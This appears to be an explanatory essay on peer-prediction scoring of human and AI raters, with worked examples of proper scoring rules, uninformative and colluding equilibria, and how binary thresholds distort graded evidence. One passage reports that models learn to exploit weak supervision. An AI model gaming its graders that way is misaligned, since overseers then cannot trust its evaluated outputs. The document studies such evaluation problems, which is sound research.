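# Peer-prediction scoring of human and AI raters: do truthfulness guarantees survive when graded evidence becomes a yes-or-no verdict?

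## How raters are scored when no correct answer is known

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring judgments when no correct answer is known. A rater gives a verdict on an item, such as an essay, a photograph or a chatbot's answer, and the rater's score depends on how that verdict compares with other raters' verdicts on the same item. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods. Many of them come with a proof that a rater who expects the others to be honest cannot score higher, on average, by lying.

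Much of the present demand for such judgments comes from artificial intelligence. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read real users' ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Varsha Bansal's report for the Guardian, reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), describes the work more fully. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI output for Google. One of them said that a rater sees a prompt and two sample responses, picks the response that fits the guidelines better and marks any violations. Other raters then get the same cases, and if their ratings differ, they meet to resolve the difference. In this worker's experience, the more domineering rater got their way.

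Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this rating. In this arrangement, called "LLM-as-a-judge", one model grades another model's output according to written instructions. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models on the work of AI agents that call software tools. They say that in deployment there is usually no correct reference answer.

### Test questions, majorities and agreement statistics

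Companies have long guarded against careless raters with golden questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing such a test in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, which should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them, they ran a reward model (a model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer) over existing data and kept the response pairs on which it was most confident. In an experiment with 90 people, these questions separated good raters from poor ones better than the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

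Because the answers to golden questions must be certain, the questions can detect inattention but reveal very little about where a rater draws the line on doubtful items. Suppose a rater should pass an answer only when at least 80% sure that it is good. On a golden question, any attentive rater is close to 0% or 100% sure, so someone who passes everything above 40% will still get the whole test right. Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that raters respond to a fixed pass mark for the bonus by easing off until their performance is close to it. With n golden questions, the randomness in who gets the bonus therefore shrinks only at the rate 1/√(n log n), rather than exponentially as in a standard statistical test.

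When no answer key exists, evaluators often use the majority label instead. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test suite for AI agents that work with images, three people labelled each of 100 recorded runs as a pass or a fail, and the majority label became the reference. The developers then chose their AI judge by its agreement with that label. The choice of reference can change a judge's score considerably. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites an AI judge whose agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority of experts.

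Paying people to match others also encourages them to give the answer they expect from others instead of their own best answer. In Lehmann's example, a rater who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph, but doubts that anyone else will, does better to write "lynx".

Raters can also agree often by chance when one answer is common. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), AI agents attempted real freelance projects, and trained raters judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The raters agreed more than 94% of the time. But the best agent of October 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, and two raters who each passed one project in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. This comparison is rough, since the raters' own pass rates may have differed. For an agent that succeeded on 40% of the projects, chance agreement would be only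 52%, so 94% would be impressive.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. If *a* is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction can be drastic. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, yet kappa was 0.12, because by this formula chance alone would have produced about 83%. A rival correction, Gwet's AC1, comes to 0.81 on the same verdicts, which by the usual labels is "almost perfect". *MM-ToolSandBox* contains a plainer case. A human labeller had passed 90 of 100 runs, and a second AI judge agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of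 0.142. A judge that simply passed everything would have agreed on 90% and had a kappa of zero.

Raters can reach a respectable kappa because they share a habit. When Verma and colleagues showed their six judges the correct sequence of tool calls, the judges agreed with one another 79.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the reference, the judges had less information, but agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.559. The instructions for the no-reference condition made full marks the default, and the verdicts clustered there.

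Taking a vote does not remove errors that all the judges share. On hard requests without a reference, the six judges together matched a programmed answer key 79.5% of the time, and the best single judge matched it 79.8% of the time. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three AI judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the consensus of human raters, while Gemini, the best of the three, had 0.75 alone.

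### Where known answers run out

As Lehmann says, peer comparison should not be used when the truth is available. A forecast about next quarter can be scored against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states their real belief. This works even if the scorer will check only a few of the forecasts. But some answers can't be checked. Only the patient knows which side effects they felt, and no one can observe the consequences of a policy that a government did not adopt. Other outcomes are so far off that the people concerned may not live to see them.

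A further difficulty with AI output is that a single right answer may not exist. Liu and colleagues contrast image labelling, where each picture has a correct label, with language tasks, which usually have none. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain why. The criterion may be vague, the item may be ambiguous, or raters may disagree on principle. A rater may also find both "yes" and "no" defensible, and a form that forces a choice hides this. Hiding it can lead to a poor choice of judge. In their study of five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation procedure selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

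In other cases a right answer exists, but the available graders cannot find it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) start from this problem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They write that strong supervision is often lacking for difficult tasks, especially when the model under test is among the most capable, and that models learn to exploit weak supervision. An expert could in principle write golden questions for such tasks, but could be certain of the answers only for the easier ones.

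Lehmann objects to simply trusting raters because accurate judgments take effort and flat pay doesn't reward it. Raters can now easily avoid that effort by using AI. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has fired several contractors for doing so. Comparing raters with their peers doesn't automatically solve this, because two raters who copy from the same chatbot will agree perfectly. In *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a score that measures how closely workers' answers are related after accounting for a language model's own labels.

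### Signals, reports and equilibria

When a rater's pay depends on what other raters submit, the raters are playing a game in the economist's sense. The proofs about honesty are about that game, so they use terms from game theory.

A rater's *signal* is what the rater privately observes about an item, and the *report* is what the rater submits. When only two verdicts are possible, H ("high") means acceptable and L ("low") means not acceptable. A *peer* is another rater of the same item, whose report the scorer uses to score the first rater. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which the scorer does not have.

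A *strategy* is a rule that assigns a report to each signal a rater might receive, such as "report what you saw" or "report H whatever you saw". The theory usually assumes that raters know how signals are distributed, use Bayes' rule to work out what a peer has probably seen, and want the highest expected pay. Strategies form an *equilibrium* (in full, a Bayes–Nash equilibrium) if no rater can expect to earn more by switching to another strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. An equilibrium doesn't have to be honest. For example, if raters earn a dollar whenever two reports match, "everybody always reports H" is an equilibrium, even though the reports reveal nothing about what the raters saw.

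Most proofs also assume that the signals a rater can observe match the reports the rater can give. In what can be called the *binary-signal model*, a rater observes either H or L and reports either H or L. A *truthful* rater reports the signal they saw, and a scoring method is called truthful when, at least, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) identify this match between signals and reports as the field's standard assumption and object that an essay contains far more information than an impression of "high" or "low".

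The assumption still appears in current work on AI. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, each participant holds one private answer from a set of possible answers, and honesty means submitting that answer. This does little harm if the answers are free text, because participants can express doubt in what they write. But the answers can also be the letters of a multiple-choice question, and a participant who is 60% sure of B cannot express that uncertainty by choosing a letter.

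Suppose a rater is judging a chatbot's answer about whether two medicines are safe together. The main advice looks right, but one sentence about the dose is vague and the cited source will not open, so the rater is about 70% confident that the answer is acceptable. The right report is H if the guidelines require a pass whenever an answer is more likely good than bad, but L if they require at least 80% confidence for a pass. So the H or L that the model treats as an observation depends partly on the instructions.

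The same thing is easier to see in AI judges, because some of them output a number. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) had judges give continuous scores to 517 attempts at a coding task, then split each judge's scores at that judge's own median to compute kappa. When a model has to choose a rating directly, its ratings vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same response ten times, and one rating in five, often more, differed from the judge's most common one. Some of that variation comes from the randomness with which language models pick their words, but it is hard to reconcile with a judge that has observed a clean H. The raters in Mazeika and colleagues' study chose among three grades (worse than the human professional's work, as good, or better), and the published success rate merges the top two.

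The designer picks a signal level, the *announced threshold* τ, and asks raters to report H above it and L otherwise. With graded evidence, "truthful" can only mean following that instruction. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy decision, and in practice it changes. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters in the Guardian report, found that responses that were unacceptable one year had become permissible the next (Google says that its policies on hate speech did not change). Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a teacher who sets a high bar for good marks in a class where students grade one another.

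### The acceptability example

A small numerical example lets us check what each scoring method does to such an instruction. Suppose half of all items are acceptable, and each rater of an item receives a signal *s* between 0 and 1. The signal has density 2*s* for acceptable items, so high values are more common, and density 2(1 − *s*) for unacceptable items, so low values are more common. At *s* = 0.9 the densities are 1.8 and 0.2, so a signal near 0.9 comes from an acceptable item nine times as often as from an unacceptable one. Two raters' signals for the same item are independent given whether the item is acceptable, so the signals are related only through its quality.

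Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item is acceptable after a rater has seen the signal s:

P(acceptable | s) = (½ · 2s) / (½ · 2s + ½ · 2(1 − s)) = s / (s + 1 − s) = s.

The signal s is thus the rater's own probability that the item is acceptable, so a rater with s = 0.7 is 70% sure that it is. The denominator in this calculation is the density of s over all items, which equals 1 for every value of s. Signals are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, for example.

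The designer announces a threshold of 0.8. This is a sensible choice if passing a bad item does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, because the expected harms then balance at s = 0.8 (a 20% chance of a harm of 4 against an 80% chance of a harm of 1). Since signals are spread evenly, a rater who follows the instruction passes 20 of every 100 items on average, marking them H. Of these, 18 are acceptable and 2 are not. The other 80 get L, including 32 acceptable ones. If the rater used 0.5 instead, 50 items would get H, and 12 or 13 of those would be bad.

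The binary-signal model treats signals of 0.81 and 0.99 as the same observation, H, even though the odds that the item is acceptable are a little over 4 to 1 at 0.81 and 99 to 1 at 0.99. A rater at 0.81 has almost the same evidence as a rater at 0.79, but the designer's threshold of 0.8 requires them to give opposite reports. A rater who cares only about pay is concerned with what the peer is likely to report about the same item, not with the threshold itself, and so may not keep to it.

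## The Miller–Resnick–Zeckhauser score and why honest reporting pays

Rewarding raters for agreement gives them a reason to hide an unusual observation, such as a bad experience with an eBay seller who has a stellar record. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) looked for a payment that avoids this problem. Their solution, published in *Management Science* in 2005, gave peer prediction its name. The scorer works out what a rater who saw H would expect a peer to report, and does the same for L. The scorer then pays the rater according to how well the expectation that matches their report predicts the peer's actual report.

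### Paying for forecasts

The method relies on proper scoring rules, which Faltings (2023), in *Using Incentives to Obtain Truthful Information*, explains with the weather. Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be fine with probability p, and announces the probability q. The *quadratic rule* pays

A forecaster who reports probability q of a fine day scores 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the day is fine, and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it is not.

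Faltings adds 1 to every payment, so a forecaster who announces a 0.8 chance of fine weather gets 1.92 if the day is fine and 0.72 if it is not. If the forecaster believes 0.8, the expected payment is 0.8 · 1.92 + 0.2 · 0.72 = 1.68. Announcing 0.5 would pay 1.50 in either weather. In general, announcing q while believing p lowers the expected payment by 2(p − q)², so the forecaster expects to earn the most by announcing p.

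The *logarithmic rule* pays ln q if the day is fine and ln(1 − q) if it is not. A false forecast lowers the average payment by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is again zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. A rule is *strictly proper* if the honest forecast is the single best one. It stays strictly proper if the scorer multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds a constant, which is useful because logarithmic scores are never positive. Miller and colleagues see no clear general reason to prefer one rule to another. In their example with normally distributed signals, the logarithmic payments had about a fifth less variance than the quadratic ones for the same effort, but a rater's possible loss was unlimited.

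### From a report to a forecast

Since there is no outcome to check, the scorer uses another rater's report as the outcome. For each item, the method works like this:

1. The scorer starts with a *prior*, meaning the probability of each type of item ("good" or "bad", say) before anyone has looked at it. The scorer also knows how likely each signal is for each type.
2. Each rater privately sees a signal and submits a report without seeing the others' reports.
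3. The scorer picks a peer for each rater. Treating the rater's report *a* as the rater's signal, the scorer uses Bayes' rule to compute g(*b* | *a*), the probability that the peer will report *b*.
4. The scorer pays the rater for this forecast by a strictly proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a rater who reported *a* and whose peer reported *b* gets ln g(*b* | *a*).

The rater never has to state a probability. In the example that Miller and colleagues use, good and bad items are equally common, and a rater sees H with probability 0.85 if the item is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Suppose a rater sees L, which happens 35% of the time. Then

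g(H | L) = 0.85 · (0.15 · 0.5 / 0.35) + 0.45 · (0.55 · 0.5 / 0.35) ≈ 0.54,

where the brackets hold the probabilities that the item is good or bad after all. The same calculation for a rater who saw H gives g(H | H) ≈ 0.71. (The 2004 draft has 0.51 at this point, a misprint, but uses 0.71 afterwards.)

So even a rater who saw L thinks that the peer probably saw H, and under plain matching this rater would report H. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest report L has an expected score of

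0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69,

and the false report H has

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

Without rounding, a rater who saw L but reports H has an expected score of −0.76. If the peer reports H, the false report scores better than the honest one, −0.34 against −0.62. But if the peer reports L, it scores much worse, −1.24 against −0.77. A rater who saw H also does better to be honest, with an expected score of −0.60 against −0.67 for a false report.

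The logarithmic score and plain matching have different break-even points, meaning the probability of an H from the peer at which both reports earn the same expected score. Under plain matching it is 0.5, which is below both of the beliefs a rater can hold (0.54 and 0.71), so everyone reports H. The logarithmic score moves it to about 0.63, between the two beliefs.

This matters most when one verdict is rare, as in the acceptability example (threshold 0.8), where a rater passes 36% of acceptable items and 4% of unacceptable ones. In the binary-signal model, a rater who saw H is 90% sure that the item is acceptable, so the chance that the peer also saw H is 0.9 · 0.36 + 0.1 · 0.04, or about 33%. For a rater who saw L, it is about 17%. Both chances are below 50%, so rewarding raters for matching their peers would lead everyone to always report L. With the logarithmic score, reporting H is better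 whenever the chance that the peer saw H is above about 24%. A rater who saw H has an expected score of −0.63 for reporting H and −0.71 for reporting L.

The scorer can also make the payments large enough that raters bother to look at the item. In Miller and colleagues' example, a rater who skips the work and always reports H averages a score of −0.656 against honest peers, while one who looks and reports honestly averages −0.632, a gap of only 0.024. If looking costs the rater ten cents' worth of effort, the scorer must pay more than about $4.15 per point to make it worthwhile. Adding a constant so that no payment is ever negative then brings the average payment to about $2.50. Letting raters sometimes lose money is cheaper, and Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance so that those who lose can't leave without paying.

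### The proof and its assumptions

Miller and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that some payment schemes make honest reporting a strict equilibrium, meaning that a rater who misreports while the others report honestly earns less on average.

The result considers one rater and assumes that the peer is honest, so in the binary-signal model the peer's report is the peer's signal. It does not cover a rater who expects the peer to lie.

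A rater who sees signal *s*, uses Bayes' rule, and starts from the same prior and signal probabilities as the scorer arrives at g(· | *s*) as their belief about what the peer will report. If the rater reports *s*, the scorer does the same calculation and scores the belief the rater holds. This works only if the rater's signal is one of the available reports. With two possible signals, a rater can hold only two beliefs about the peer's report, and each available report corresponds to one of them.

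This step also depends on the *common prior*, the assumption that the raters and the scorer all start from the same probabilities. Miller and colleagues would estimate the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without the payments, the payments are unnecessary, and if they didn't, their ratings are no basis for a prior. A rater may also know something that the scorer doesn't. Miller and colleagues propose that raters report such private beliefs along with their signals, but Witkowski and Parkes show that this fails if raters report both at once. In their example, a rater who saw L and reports truthfully gets a forecast of 0.34 for H, but would get the same forecast and the same pay by reporting H and a much lower prior. They instead ask for the prior belief before the rater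 sees the item.

Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the forecast that matches the rater's belief has the highest expected score. The proof assumes raters are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this assumption often undesirable and sometimes unrealistic, and looks for scores under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. Miller and colleagues mention an older remedy, which is to treat the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. A rater with ordinary expected-utility preferences then wants the highest probability, however they feel about risk.

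The last step is to show that a false report earns strictly less, which it does if it leads to a different forecast. This requires that any two different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer's signal, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. They prove that it fails only by coincidence, meaning that a tiny change in the probabilities would restore it. A designer can still build a scheme that violates it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of AI agents that do economic theory, includes a failed attempt to reward honest grading. The scheme scored each grader with a statistic built to be independent of that grader's own signal. Always submitting the same grade would therefore do at least as well as honest grading, and the system's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

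Stochastic relevance requires only that the beliefs differ, and the difference can be very small. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, give the example of a restaurant that satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every rate equally likely. A satisfied customer expects another to be satisfied with probability 0.62, and a dissatisfied one with probability 0.57. Under the quadratic rule, a satisfied customer expects a score of 0.530 for reporting honestly and 0.524 for lying. Even a small outside motive, such as friendship with the owner, could outweigh that difference unless the scorer made the scores worth more.

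### Other equilibria, some of which pay more

Proposition 1 does not rule out other equilibria. If all the peers report H whatever they saw, a rater's best reply is also H, because g(H | H) is higher than g(H | L). In Miller and colleagues' example, everyone then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 every time, while honest raters average −0.63. Everyone reporting L is also an equilibrium, but it scores −0.77, which is worse than honesty. In the acceptability example, however, always reporting L scores better than honesty, at −0.18 against −0.49.

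In the binary-signal model, one of the uninformative equilibria has to pay more than honesty. There are four possible payments, one for each pair of reports. When a peer's H is more likely after an H than after an L, a score that rewards honesty has to pay more for agreement than for disagreement, whichever report the peer gives. The largest payment is therefore one for agreement. Honest raters get a mixture of all four payments, while raters who all give the report that earns the largest one get it every time. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, cite their own earlier proof that every truthful binary scheme with a single peer has this problem. In their example, customers of a plumber earn $1.54 if two reports of good work match, $2.62 if two reports of bad work match, and nothing otherwise. An honest customer can expect to earn $1 more than a liar after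 either signal, and about $1.40 on average. If the customers all report bad work every time, they get $2.62 each.

Kong and colleagues classified every equilibrium of the binary method with positively correlated signals and found between seven and nine. These include honest reporting, the two constant answers, and several in which raters randomise. In one randomised equilibrium of the restaurant example, every customer ignores their experience and reports "satisfied" 59% of the time. These mixtures seem unlikely to arise in practice because they require exact probabilities, but a group can easily agree on a constant answer. Always reporting "satisfied" scores 0.715 in that example, against about 0.52 for honesty.

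To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and balancing the budget by making each rater pay some other rater's score. The payments then add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. This removes the attraction of the constant answers. But in any equilibrium where all the raters behave alike, each of them averages zero, so the honest equilibrium pays no better than the others of this kind.

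### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Jurca and Faltings compare each report with several others. Even the best products are occasionally defective, so honest reports about them are rarely unanimous. If the scorer compares a rater with at least four others and pays most when the rater matches all but one of them, raters who all give the same answer never earn the highest payments. A computer search finds payments that satisfy all the conditions. According to Faltings, three reference reports can be enough, and the scorer can make honesty the only equilibrium. But Jurca and Faltings consider only raters who don't randomise.

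Kong and colleagues also deal with raters who randomise. They first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports carry some information. This leaves the two equilibria in which every rater always gives the same answer. To make these unattractive, the scorer fines a rater whenever all the other raters have given the same report. A rater can't influence their own fine, so it doesn't change anyone's best reply, and the equilibria stay the same. But in the two constant equilibria, everyone pays the fine every time.

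Honest raters also incur the penalty when the others all happen to agree, which is common in small groups. Kong and colleagues therefore need enough raters to make honest unanimity rare. They calculate that 30 raters are enough for items whose chance of an H is between 50% and 90%. That is a lot for one item, given that *MM-ToolSandBox* used three labellers per run. The scorer must still know the prior, and H and L must not be equally common.

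If the two labels were equally common, the scorer could not tell honest raters from raters who had all agreed to swap the labels. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove for a large class of methods that when the scorer doesn't know the prior, honesty can't always pay strictly more than such a swap. Their own method comes as close as this allows. It asks raters for a forecast as well as a signal, and honesty pays as much as any relabelling and strictly more than every other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy. They consider swapping labels unnatural and risky for the raters, since it takes much coordination and brings no extra pay.

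Qiu and colleagues use a related score for language models. A separate model, the expert, assigns a probability to the peer's answer before and after seeing the rater's answer, and the rater's score is the increase in log probability. If everyone always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without seeing the rater's answer, so the increase is zero. Under this score, honest raters in Miller and colleagues' example would average about 0.015, compared with zero for raters who always reported H. Qiu and colleagues state, as a known theorem, that with a common prior no equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty. Their own result is that when priors differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are many models and experts and their priors come from the same population.

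The theorem requires the expert's forecasts to reflect how the raters actually report. If the expert kept using the probabilities for honest raters while every rater always reported H, each rater would score ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, and the uninformative equilibrium would again have the higher score.

### Reporting a continuous signal in full

The method also works with more than two signals. Miller and colleagues extend it to real-valued signals by replacing probabilities with densities, and the same proof holds if the rater reports the signal's exact value.

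Suppose that raters in the acceptability example submit *s* itself, with no threshold. A rater with signal *s* believes that the item is acceptable with probability *s*, so the peer's signal *x* has the density

g(*x* | *s*) = *s* · 2*x* + (1 − *s*) · 2(1 − *x*).

This is a straight line with slope 4*s* − 2. Different signals give different slopes, so stochastic relevance holds. If the rater reports *r* instead of *s*, the quadratic rule for densities, 2g(*x* | *r*) − ∫ g(*y* | *r*)² d*y*, costs them

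∫ (g(*y* | *s*) − g(*y* | *r*))² d*y* = (4/3)(*s* − *r*)²

on average. The cost is zero only when *r* = *s*, so honesty is again a strict equilibrium. A rater at 0.79 who reports 0.81 loses only about 0.0005 points, and one who reports 0.5 loses 0.11. Small errors are cheap, but no signal makes it profitable to shade the report up or down. The designer could apply the threshold of 0.8 to the submitted numbers afterwards without changing anyone's pay.

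Miller and colleagues' own example is a normally distributed quality that each rater observes with some noise. A higher signal raises both the rater's estimate of the quality and the signal they expect the peer to have, so different signals again lead to different beliefs. If raters differ in how precisely they observe the quality, they must report that precision too, because the scorer needs it to reproduce their beliefs.

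A continuous signal becomes a problem when the form has fewer options than the signal has values, as Frongillo and colleagues stress. Miller and colleagues have a theorem on coarse reports, but it covers only two types of item and cutoffs chosen to suit the scoring rule. On a form that offers only H and L, the scorer can assign only two forecasts, and neither matches what a rater at 0.79 believes about the peer.

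## What changes when a rater must turn graded evidence into yes or no

When a rater can report only H or L and one peer's report decides the score, the rater's choice depends only on *p*, the probability the rater assigns to the peer reporting H. The rater's opinion of the item matters for pay only because it affects *p*.

### The cutoff in a payment table

A score of this kind amounts to a table of four payments. Let M(*a*, *b*) be the payment to a rater who reports *a* when the peer reports *b*. The rater expects p · M(H,H) + (1 − p) · M(H,L) from reporting H, and p · M(L,H) + (1 − p) · M(L,L) from reporting L. So H is the better report exactly when

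p · [M(H,H) − M(L,H)] > (1 − p) · [M(L,L) − M(H,L)].

The first bracket, A for short, is what the rater gains by agreeing with a peer who reports H. The second, B, is the gain from agreeing with a peer who reports L. Both are positive in any table that rewards honesty when signals are positively correlated, so we can rearrange the inequality to

p > c, where c = B / (A + B).

A rater expects a higher score from reporting H than from reporting L when they think the probability that the peer will report H is above a threshold *c*. Under plain matching, A and B are equal and the threshold is 0.5. Other tables have other thresholds, but each table has only one, and it is the same for every rater.

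Now suppose the designer announces a threshold τ and all the other raters follow it. A rater whose signal is just above τ is supposed to buy the ticket, and a rater just below is supposed to decline. The first will do so only if p is at least c, and the second only if p is at most c. But if beliefs change continuously with the signal, these two raters have almost the same p. For a rater exactly at the threshold, p must therefore equal c. Since G(τ) is this boundary rater's probability that the peer's signal is at or below τ, the condition is

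1 − G(τ) = c.

Frongillo and colleagues prove this for plain matching, where the condition becomes G(τ) = ½, and their proof carries over to any c. The condition is necessary for a threshold equilibrium. It is also sufficient if a higher signal always makes an H from the peer more likely, because then everyone above τ has a p above c and everyone below τ has a p below c. It is still sufficient if p sometimes dips as the signal rises, as long as p crosses c only once. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a grader who reads a well-written essay with a lot of em dashes. The grader may be slightly less confident that someone else will give it a high mark, because an AI might have written it, but the best report is still clear.

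They also note a resemblance to jury-voting models, in which each juror turns continuous evidence into one of two votes and the equilibrium is again a threshold. But the jurors in those models all want the correct verdict, while the raters here want to be paid, and their pay doesn't depend on whether the verdict is correct.

### Why the proof for two signals misses this

In the binary-signal model, the forecast for "a rater who saw H" is an average over all raters whose signals are above the threshold τ. The proof of honesty relies on this average being higher than c and the average over all raters below τ being lower than c. This is enough to show that a rater who knew only which side of τ their signal was on would follow the instruction, but a rater who knows more than that may not.

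Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with signals that are the sum of a shared quality and private noise, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Raters earn a reward for matching, and the announced threshold is 0.1. On average, raters on either side of the threshold think there are about two chances in three that the peer is on the same side. This is over one half for both groups, so the method passes the binary test. But a rater with a signal of 0.11 knows that half of the variation in signals is noise, and so expects the peer's signal to be nearer the average, at about 0.055. This rater puts the chance that the peer is above 0.1 at only 0.48, and should report L.

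The problem would disappear if signals never fell within some gap around the threshold τ, because any c between the beliefs at the gap's two edges would then work. The binary-signal model in effect assumes such a gap.

### The acceptability example at 0.8

The figures in this part are an original calculation and come from none of the papers. When peers use the threshold of 0.8, they report H for 36% of acceptable items and 4% of unacceptable ones. A rater with signal *s* thinks that the item is acceptable with probability s, so

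p = 0.36s + 0.04(1 − s) = 0.04 + 0.32s.

The binary-signal model has only two beliefs, 0.328 after H and 0.168 after L, and the scorer uses these as its forecasts. They correspond to the average signals above and below the threshold, 0.9 and 0.4. Because the quadratic loss is proportional to the squared error, a rater does better with the forecast closer to their own belief, so the cutoff is the midpoint between the two forecasts, 0.248.

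A rater reaches the cutoff of p = 0.248 at s = 0.65. Anyone with a signal between 0.65 and 0.8 therefore earns more by reporting H, although they are instructed to report L. The logarithmic rule does slightly worse, with a cutoff of 0.242, which a rater reaches at s = 0.63.

A rater's choice stays the same if the scorer rescales the payments or adds an amount that depends only on the peer's report. The quadratic score therefore leads to the same choices as a scheme that pays $1 when both raters report H, 33 cents when both report L, and nothing when they differ. Under that scheme, a rater at 0.79 expects 29 cents for reporting H and 23 cents for reporting L, so following the instruction to report L costs six cents. For comparison, honest raters average about 29 cents an item.

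If one rater lowers the threshold for passing an item to 0.65 while the others stay at 0.8, that rater passes 35 of every 100 items instead of 20. About six of those are bad, compared with two before. If rejecting a good item counts as one unit of harm and passing a bad one counts as four, the harm from this rater's verdicts rises from 40 to about 46 units per 100 items.

The error can also make raters too strict. In this example, signals are spread evenly, so the average above the announced threshold τ is (1 + τ)/2 and the average below it is τ/2. The quadratic rule puts the border halfway between these averages, at ¼ + τ/2, which is also halfway between τ and 0.5. The border therefore equals τ only when τ is 0.5. For a threshold of 0.2, the border is at 0.35, so raters reject items with signals between 0.2 and 0.35 that they should pass.

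Other scoring rules can't avoid the problem in general, because the binary test allows any c between 0.168 and 0.328. A rater's best threshold against honest peers could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on which value of c the scorer picks.

The scorer can fix this by setting the cutoff to the belief of a rater exactly at the threshold. A rater at s = 0.8 has p = 0.04 + 0.32 · 0.8 = 0.296, so the price of the ticket should be 0.296. In the money version, the scorer raises the payment for a matching L from 33 to 42 cents and changes nothing else. A rater at 0.79 then does better with L, and one at 0.81 does better with H, by about half a cent each. The announced threshold is now an equilibrium, but if the other raters' threshold shifted slightly, raters would move further away from the announced one.

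The same method works for every other threshold in the example. If peers use τ, they report H for a share 1 − τ² of acceptable items and (1 − τ)² of unacceptable ones, so

1 − G(τ) = τ(1 − τ²) + (1 − τ)³.

The correct price falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the threshold τ rises. It is 0.704 for a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 for 0.5, and 0.172 for 0.9. Each price therefore suits only one threshold, and the unrepaired price of 0.248 is correct only for a threshold of about 0.84.

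The repair has a cost, since it reduces the reward for looking at the item at all:

| | Unrepaired quadratic score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff c | 0.248 | 0.296 |
| Payment when both report H | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Payment when both report L | $0.33 | $0.42 |
| One rater's best threshold if peers use 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Extra pay per item for following the 0.8 threshold, compared with always reporting L | 2.1 cents | 0.9 cents |

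Under the repaired score, raters just above the threshold gain almost nothing from reporting H. Only the few with signals near 1 gain much more, and their gain is at most nine cents. The scorer can scale up all the payments, but must more than double them to restore the original reward for following the threshold.

### The 2005 result on coarse reports

Miller and colleagues recognized part of this problem in their original paper. They note that a full account of a restaurant meal might take pages, while a rating form offers one to five stars, and they ask when payments can lead people to choose the option closest to what they observed. They answer this in Proposition 3 for items of two types, good and bad, with signals between 0 and 1.

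The proposition requires the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that the density of a signal for good items, divided by its density for bad items, rises strictly with the signal. A higher signal is therefore always stronger evidence that the item is good. In the acceptability example the ratio is s/(1 − s), which satisfies the condition. Under this condition, for any number of options, there is some way to divide the signals into that many intervals, and some set of payments, that makes it an equilibrium for raters to report the interval that contains their signal.

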